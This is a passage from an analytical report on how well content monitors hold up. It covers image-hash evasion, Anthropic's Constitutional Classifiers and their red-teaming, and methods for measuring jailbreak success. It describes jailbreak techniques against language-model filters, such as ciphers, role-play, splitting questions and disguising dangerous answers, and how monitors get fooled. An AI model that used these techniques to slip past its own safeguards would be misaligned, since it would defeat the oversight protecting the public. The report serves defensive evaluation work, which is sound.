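In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are all notably robust. They attacked 100 images, seeing only the hashes, and allowed about 5,000 queries per image and limited how much each image could change. Under these conditions, they never forced a match on any of the three algorithms, but they evaded PhotoDNA with up to 92% of the images.

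| Work | Hash and access | Forged matches | Evasion | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* | NeuralHash, white-box | 90.81% of 10,000 | 100% of 10,000 | About 1,190 steps to forge, 5 to evade |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA, black-box | 17 or 25–27 of 30 | Demonstrated | About 4 hours to forge, under 1 to evade |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ, black-box | 30 of 30 | Not tested | About 3 hours |
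| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA, white-box | Close or equal to 100% | Close or equal to 100% | Seconds or minutes on a laptop |
| Madden and colleagues | All three, black-box | 0% | PhotoDNA 92%, NeuralHash 28%, PDQ 1% | About 5,000 queries |

The 92% figure hardly supports a claim of robustness, and the lower figures depend on the query limit. Madden and colleagues themselves report that Prokos and colleagues used about two million queries to forge PhotoDNA matches and 600,000 for PDQ. An earlier attack, with the same limit on visible change, evaded PDQ 73% of the time using up to eight million queries. A limit of 5,000 queries is realistic for someone who must send every attempt to a company's server, but someone with a copy of the function can compute as many hashes as they like in private. Copies of PhotoDNA, PDQ and the original NeuralHash are in circulation.

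Madden and colleagues' main results also depend on how they defined success. A forged hash had to differ from the target's in at most 10% of its bits, and an evading hash had to differ from the original's in more than 30%. An image whose hash changed by 20% therefore counted as a failed evasion, even though a system that accepts differences of up to 10% would miss it. Counting bits is also a poor way to compare PhotoDNA hashes, which are lists of numbers. Changing one number from 127 to 128 flips all eight of its bits but barely changes the hash. The 0% and 92% figures are therefore not reliable guides to what happens when an operator compares the numbers themselves.

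Madden and colleagues also tested a defence that flips 10% of the hash bits at random. It cut evasion of PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% and of NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. But an attacker who can hash the same image repeatedly may be able to average out the random flips, and an attacker with an unmodified copy of the function avoids them entirely.

### Testing Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Apple responded to the collisions by saying it had designed the system with them in mind. Its servers could not decrypt anything about an account's matches until there were about 30. The servers would then use a second, undisclosed hash to compare low-resolution copies of the matching images with known abuse images. Staff would look at any images that still matched before closing the account or reporting the user.

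If each of N innocent photographs has the same chance p of matching, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least 30 matches is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from 30 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of N. With 10,000 photographs and the earlier illustrative rate for portraits, p = 0.057%, the owner should expect 5.7 accidental matches, and the chance of reaching 30 is about 0.7 in a trillion. That just meets Apple's promise of less than one in a trillion.

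A larger library, or photographs that tend to match together, would break the promise.

| Library of portraits | How matches occur | Expected matches | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Independently | 5.7 | 0.7 in a trillion |
| 20,000 | Independently | 11.4 | 3 in a million |
| 50,000 | Independently | 28.5 | 41% |
| 10,000 | In groups of five | 5.7 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | In groups of ten | 5.7 | 2% |

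If accidental matches are independent, a threshold of 30 keeps the risk below one in a trillion as long as the expected number of them stays below about 5.8. That allows a library of 5.8 million photographs at Apple's assumed rate of one in a million, but only about 10,000 at the rate for portraits. The safety of the threshold therefore depends on the kinds of pictures a person keeps. Open Privacy, a non-profit research group, objected that Apple had said almost nothing about its test photographs.

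The last two rows of the table represent burst shots, slightly different pictures that a phone takes in quick succession. Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, warned that one unlucky burst could produce several matches, because Apple's system for removing duplicate photographs would not merge the pictures. If the library is made up entirely of bursts of ten, and all ten pictures match whenever one does, three unlucky bursts reach the threshold. Real bursts should be less dangerous, since NeuralHash often gives near-duplicates different hashes.

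The calculation does not apply to planted images, because the attacker has chosen them to match. At a success rate of 90.81%, an attacker would need about 33 attempts to make 30 forgeries, and could check each one before sending it. A few might still fail to match, because NeuralHash can give slightly different hashes on different hardware. Finding out which hashes are on the list is harder. Apple encrypted the list on its phones, but anyone who has one of the listed abuse images can compute its hash. The attacker must also get the forgeries into the target's iCloud photo library, since Apple did not plan to scan images that people only received as messages.

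The second hash and the reviewers would have to stop such an attack. The second hash helps only if images that fool NeuralHash rarely fool it too. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish figures on how far the two hashes overlap, which it could do without revealing how the second one works. According to 9to5Mac, software developer Brad Dwyer found that CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, could easily tell the first published colliding pair apart. That is mildly encouraging, but the pair was designed to fool only NeuralHash.

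Apple's reviewers would have judged whether an image showed abuse, regardless of which database entry it matched. A kitten picture with a forged hash would therefore not have led to a report, and Apple said reviewers would pass such cases to its engineers. Human review works best when the forged picture is clearly harmless and reviewers have few cases to examine.

People could still easily evade the scan by not using iCloud Photos. Educated Guesswork suggests that if Apple changed NeuralHash periodically, each new version would probably catch some images altered to evade the previous one.

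### Why server-side scanning is easier to protect

A company that hashes images on its own servers can keep the hash function, the list of hashes and the result of each comparison secret. The function may not stay secret, though. Somebody extracted a copy of PhotoDNA from forensic software in 2020, and it was online by 2021. But an attacker with that copy still does not know which hashes are on a company's list, or whether a particular upload was flagged.

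Scanning on a user's device exposes much of this information. The hash function has to be on every phone, where people can reverse-engineer it. In the simplest designs, the phone also stores the list, so a user can test an image against it before sending, without the company knowing. Apple's encryption prevented this by hiding the result of each comparison even from the phone. Other designs keep the list on a server but send the server a hash of every image, and Deryck and colleagues showed how much such a hash can reveal.

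Human review also protects people better on a server that stores unencrypted images than in an end-to-end encrypted service. Prokos and colleagues point out that the company can already see unencrypted images, so a reviewer who checks a false match exposes nothing new. End-to-end encryption is supposed to let only the sender and recipient read a message, so a false match that sends a private image to the company breaks that privacy, even though the reviewer can prevent a wrongful report.

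An attacker may want false matches even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who alters an abuse image until its hash matches that of a lawful picture, such as a political campaign image, and gets the altered image onto the list of known abuse images. The system then flags everyone who shares the campaign image, and an attacker with access to the alerts learns who they are. Such access is plausible, since US prosecutors charged former Twitter employees in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia.

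Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. That would stop one organisation from adding a political picture on its own. It might not stop the attack Prokos and colleagues describe, because the altered image does show abuse, and both organisations could list it in good faith.

On-device scanning has an advantage in accountability. Apple promised that researchers could inspect the matching code and that users could confirm they had the same list as everyone else. When a company scans images on its servers, users usually have to trust the company. But attackers can inspect the on-device code too, and Apple had to keep its extra protection against forgeries, the second hash, secret on its servers.

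### What carries over to text monitors

Forging a PhotoDNA match took hours with a black-box copy and at most minutes once researchers had the formula. A text classifier that people can download should likewise be easier to attack than one that runs only on a server. A buyer should ask how many queries the testers had, what they saw after each one, and what they counted as success.

Rules that require several flags before acting against an account have the same weakness as Apple's threshold. A computer security teacher asks many similar questions, so false alarms on that account will cluster, as they do for near-identical photos taken in a burst. Someone who can insert text into another person's conversations can also try to trigger the remaining flags needed to reach the threshold.

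Researchers can measure how much an image has changed, and a small value usually means that people see the same picture. Text has no agreed equivalent. Counting changed words does not work, because deleting "not" from a safety instruction reverses its meaning, while a translation changes every word and preserves the meaning. Two teams testing text monitors therefore cannot make their results comparable by agreeing on a distortion limit like the one Madden and colleagues used. A claim that a text monitor withstands small changes means little unless its maker specifies which changes count as small.

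Text monitors also lack some protections that image matching has. Forging an image match requires knowing a hash on the list, so keeping the list secret helps. A text monitor classifies material that isn't on any list, and anyone who has read the operator's policy can guess what it is likely to flag. Reviewers can see at once that a kitten picture is a false match, but they may disagree about whether a paragraph on chemistry is dangerous. Evasion can be harder with text, though, because a reworded request must still draw a useful answer from the model, while an altered image only has to look the same.

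## Building a filter for a language model's answers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and redesigned them in 2026. They learn from written rules what to block in a conversation with a language model. Anthropic built them to stop determined users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in plain English of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks content about acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals but allows school chemistry and the properties of household products. They found that listing the allowed content was essential for keeping the filter from refusing too much.

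A language model without safety training then writes questions that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other models translate these examples, paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. One also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless material collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than finding and labelling real ones. More training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers all improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

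The 2025 filter consists of two classifiers, both of them language models trained further for this job. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word). Users see the answer as the model produces it, so the operator can stop an answer but cannot take back what is already on the screen. The score after each token therefore estimates whether the complete answer will turn out harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. One high score is enough to do this, so by the later part of training the researchers no longer use the score s at each token on its own. They use the highest score so far:

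pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ).

Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. An output classifier may not recognise an answer written in code, for example, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. In their tests, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts written by human testers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both cut it to 0.5%.

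### Two tests of two different filters

Anthropic's best-known results from 2025 come from two different filters. Human red-teamers attacked a prototype for about two months, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This meant a single way of asking that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours". None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six.

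However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a public product. The researchers then built a more practical filter. It had smaller classifiers, new thresholds, a longer list of allowed content, and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They ran an automated test of it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques excluded from its training. The model refused over 95% of these attempts with the filter and 14% without it.

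The practical filter increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is 19 more refusals, which could be due to chance. The refusal rate rose more noticeably for harmless questions about chemistry.

The 95% and 14% figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks. For the automated test, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary safety training failed on 86% of these, but on only about 14% of the human testers' prompts. The researchers think the 14% figure is low because testers often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filter.

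The human test also exposed problems outside the classifiers. The most successful reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the automatic grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by prompting very long answers that happened to cover the grader's list. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. An operator should therefore test the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

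### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter for chemical-weapons questions, this time with eight questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and started more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

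Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept triggering the filter.

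During the earlier test, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus by arguing that building a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. Suppose there are ten independent steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, which is roughly what their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

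That calculation assumes the attacker has no other source of help. Someone with good answers for six steps might find the other four in a textbook or from another model. The defence works better against attackers who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, the group Sharma and colleagues had in mind. For attackers with some training, Willison's objection is reasonable, and the number of partial successes matters.

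### Judging the question and the answer together

After further testing, Anthropic identified two kinds of attack that still worked against the 2025 design. In one, the user breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them back together. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier then receives what looks like a recipe, without the prompt that explains the disguise.

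The disguises can also make the model less capable. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, some cut its score from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered the score much less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Human red teamers found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate. But the classifier has to process the conversation as well as the answer, and the filter needed 50% more compute than the 2025 design.

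### A cheap first stage

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. This two-stage design needed 27.8% of the compute of the 2025 filter, because the larger classifier handled only a small part of the traffic.

False alarms are acceptable at the first stage, but misses are more serious because the second stage never checks an exchange that passes the first. An attacker therefore only has to fool the smaller, weaker classifier, unless its threshold is low enough to make up for its weakness.

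### Adding a probe

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. After each token, the probe takes the model's activations from every layer, ψₜ, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b.

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

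A basic probe of this kind did not work as well, so the researchers made two changes to its training. The first was to average z over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single odd word could otherwise stop a harmless answer. The second dealt with the labels, which apply to a whole exchange although the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the harmless opening they share. The researchers therefore gave each token a weight in training of

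wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and so a large penalty.

The researchers compared designs on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. They set each design's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, though the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more.

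In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second stage. There, the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can shape the model's answer more easily than its internal activations. The comparison on 7,000 exchanges cannot confirm this, because the researchers had collected the attacks beforehand and nobody was adapting them to the probe. Red teaming of the final system tested the probe and classifier together, so it does not show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

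### Do the tests show that the final version is safest?

Cunningham and colleagues ran a separate red-teaming campaign against each of the four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, the lowest rate of the four.

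| Design | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
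| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals in the last column follow from the paper's counts but do not appear in the paper. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and m is the number expected in a campaign, the chance of finding none is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of finding exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. For the final system, the upper end of the interval is 5.57, the value of m at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%. The lower end is 0.025, the value of m at which the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%. Dividing both by 198 gives the rates per thousand attempts.

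The interval for the final system includes the measured rates of all three other designs. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage design without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in a campaign of this size, and would find one or none 48% of the time. If the measured rates are the true ones, reliably distinguishing these two designs would take nearly 8 million attempts on each, or almost 70,000 hours at the testers' pace.

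The evidence is better for judging the question and answer together. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against the three designs that do this, combined, and 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers. If all the designs were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in favour of judging them together would occur only about 4% to 5% of the time. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats attempts as independent, although one skilled tester may make thousands of them.

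The campaigns also differed in ways unrelated to the filters. For the last two designs, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top prize to $35,000. They counted attempts only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the count depends partly on how often the filter refuses. The final system also refused more traffic than the two-stage design without a probe, so its lower vulnerability rate, if real, could come partly from a stricter threshold.

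The fixed collection of 7,000 exchanges allows a fairer ranking, because every design faced the same attacks at the same refusal rate. The results favour combining a probe with a classifier. It is also well established that the final system needs about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that using the filter to guard its Claude Opus 4.0 model would add roughly 1% to the compute required.

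The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase measured in 2025 on 5,000 conversations. Against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design on live traffic, the drop is about 32%. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers everything the filter would have refused, including any harmful requests. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference website gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, figures that match the two-stage design without a probe.

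No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The programme had not found one for the two-stage design either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a filter would withstand a better-equipped attacker.

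### Narrow subjects and blocked researchers

All these results concern a small set of forbidden subjects and users who can only send prompts. They don't show how well the method would filter fraud or harassment, where harmful and harmless requests are often much more alike. Researchers have also found that this kind of protection is weaker when outsiders can fine-tune the guarded model (train it further on their own examples).

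Even within these subjects, people whose work is closest to the forbidden material can face a far higher refusal rate than average. If one query in a thousand comes from a professional biologist, and a filter blocks half of those queries and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

Anthropic accepted much heavier blocking for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the company could not yet separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones precisely enough. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer of these switches. It says it checked that the new classifier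 still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

The same trade-off appeared in cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That rate applies to one known technique. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, still lists biology and cybersecurity as high-risk areas where extra safeguards keep the model from performing certain tasks.

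Anthropic now also relies on checking who the user is. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's announcement of its November models, describes one model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. This lets Anthropic keep a strict threshold for the public without shutting out every legitimate researcher, but researchers without approval still face the stricter filter.

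## Testing a monitor against people who adapt

Anthropic's red-teaming campaigns differed in ways that make its own filters hard to compare, and results from different organisations are even harder to compare. Most organisations report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

### What to settle before the test

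Britain's AI Security Institute calls for clear problem statements in this kind of testing in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains what such a statement needs. Two success rates are comparable only if both tests defined success in the same way, used the same kinds of forbidden request, gave attackers the same access and resources, and counted successes in the same way. Some tests report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Comparing these two rates is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

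The definition of a successful attack depends on the harm. An answer about weapons may count only if it would help somebody build one, while harassing text is harmful in itself. An attacker who gets past a monitor still needs a useful answer from the model, so a tester who counts every unflagged attack will report more successes than one who counts only those that produce harmful answers.

A success rate also means little without the monitor's false-positive rate at the same threshold. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, for example, withstood its red-teamers but refused far too many ordinary requests.

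Testers should measure the false-positive rate on realistic traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then ran the monitors on prompts from real users. One monitor flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on which model it was monitoring.

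Many papers report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a monitor gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that no operator would use. Suppose all attacks score higher than 90% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 10%. The AUROC is 0.90, but at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the monitor catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a stated low false-positive rate, separately for each family of attacks.

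### Why a list of old attacks flatters a monitor

The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. This is a good way to check that a new version has kept its old protections, but it overstates robustness because developers have often trained the monitor on the same or similar attacks. The result is also an average over the list, whereas an attacker looks for whatever works. If a monitor catches everything in nine of ten equally large families of attacks and half of the tenth, it misses only 5% of the list, but an attacker who discovers the tenth family gets through half the time.

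In an adaptive test, the testers see how the defence responds and change their approach. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes one that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with red-teamers from the AI Security Institute. They tried to hijack an AI agent by putting malicious instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest one they developed for that particular model worked 81% of the time. They developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase did not come from tailoring attacks to the test tasks.

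The gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks varies across studies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across several defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a much larger gap for 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

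A low success rate in an adaptive test may mean that the testers were unskilled or gave up early. The result is more convincing if the same people, with the same budget, defeated a comparable system.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on two recent Anthropic models. Another language model carried out the attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks disguised each request in one of six preset ways. In the main adaptive attack, the attacking model revised its prompts after seeing the replies.

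| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded, among those that got an answer | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The first two rows differ partly because each fixed attack was a single prompt, while each adaptive attack was a search that could send many. But the number of prompts probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because even with six disguises per request, the fixed attacks succeeded on at most about 1% of the requests against Opus 4.8.

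The last row distinguishes refusing more often from being harder to defeat. Across the adaptive attack and a simpler one that reworded each request once, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. When they answered adaptive attacks, the two models failed almost equally often. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came largely from refusing to answer. Against the simpler attack, Fable 5 failed on 0.7% of the attempts it answered, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

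This comparison is imperfect because the two models did not answer the same prompts. If Fable 5 refused the most dangerous ones, it answered a different mix from Opus 4.8. Refusals also protect against misuse, so the overall rate is still the one that matters for harm. The extra refusals may not be worth having if Fable 5 also refuses many harmless requests, but the study included none.

Franco tested models rather than separate monitors, and did not account for the output filters and monitoring that a company may add, so the percentages are not miss rates for any monitor. But the same confusion can arise with monitors unless testers compare them at equal false-positive rates.

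A later round added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The same two attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against it, compared with 2.7% against Fable 5 and 5.8% against Opus 4.8, so a robustness result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Because the attacking model had also changed, Franco trusts the direction of the difference in success rates more than its size.

### How many tries the attacker gets

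If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A test that tries each request only once would almost certainly miss a weakness this small on any given request.

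Even a long run of failed attacks doesn't show that a monitor will withstand a persistent attacker. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that each attempt's chance of success is below 0.3%. If it were 0.3%, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Closing accounts reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. With p = 0.1%, an attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing an account, and would need about 50 accounts to get back to a 63% chance. If the operator has exempted a tester's account from closure, the tester should say so.

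Real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI repeated its attacks on five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than average. Likewise, an average of 0.1% could mean that one request in a hundred works 10% of the time and the rest never work. Then 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed on only 1% of requests. But attackers who learn from failures can do better than the formula predicts.

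The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on a small open model. Under the original settings, the first attack succeeded 64% of the time and the second 32%. When the researchers limited both to five answers per request, which also meant restructuring the first attack's search, the first succeeded 16% of the time and the second 66%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a similar reversal as attempts increase, and proposes a way to predict success rates over many attempts from small tests.

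### Counting compute as well as attempts

Attack attempts differ greatly in how much computation they require. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how many arithmetic operations attackers needed to succeed on half of the requests. On one model with no safety training, three kinds of attack all reached 100% success within ten queries, but the computation they needed to reach 50% differed by a factor of up to 6.4.

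This measure can reveal improvements that help against only some attackers. When the researchers moved from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the most compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation. The least intensive attack needed only 2.8 times as much and still succeeded on 94% of requests, down from 99%. A developer who tested only the most intensive attack would have reported a large gain in security, but an attacker could have used the least intensive one. On a single safety-trained model, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm and was lowest for cybercrime.

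Ehghaghi and colleagues studied small open models and did not tailor attacks to particular defences, so their figures are weak evidence of how hard it is to defeat a commercial monitor. Measuring computation also leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of being caught. Operators may find the dollar cost per successful attack easier to interpret. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 0.1% of the time, a success costs about $10 on average.

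### The judge makes mistakes too

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and judged the answers in three ways. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers, and 31 merely restated the request.

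Franco used a stricter procedure. One automated scorer picked out apparent successes, then five models from different companies voted on each one, and four votes were needed to confirm it. The results depend heavily on that threshold. Across the two attacks used on all three models, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 would be 10.4% if one vote were enough and 1.4% if the vote had to be unanimous. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under every rule, so that ranking is more reliable than either percentage. The panel never saw attacks that the first scorer missed, so the true rates could be higher.

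If people have measured how often a judge errs, testers can correct for it. Let θ be the true success rate. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of real successes that it counts, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. (These are the judge's errors, not the monitor's.) The observed rate r combines real successes and mistakes:

r = tθ + f(1 − θ).

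Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (t − f).

With t = 80%, f = 5% and an observed rate of 6%, the true rate is 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%, so most of the apparent successes are the judge's mistakes.

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows how to calculate the uncertainty. Suppose the 6% came from 1,000 attacks, and people had checked the judge on 200 real successes and 200 failures. The paper's method then gives a 95% interval of 0 to about 5.4% for the true rate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, so checking the judge on more failed attacks would reduce it more than running more attacks would.

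The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close, because it divides by the difference between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also shows that measuring a judge's errors on one model and reusing them for another can be misleading. On biology exam questions, t − f for one judge was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with another's. In one comparison of these two models, the "corrected" result gave the wrong direction for the difference between them, with high confidence.

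Repeated attempts can also inflate the measured success rate of attacks. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 failed attempts at each. Testers who count a request as broken after a single success therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure as well as on single answers.

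### When the judge is close to guessing

The correction assumes that the judge is about as accurate on the attacks as on the examples used to check it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open models gave, mostly under attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance, with one right 54% of the time.

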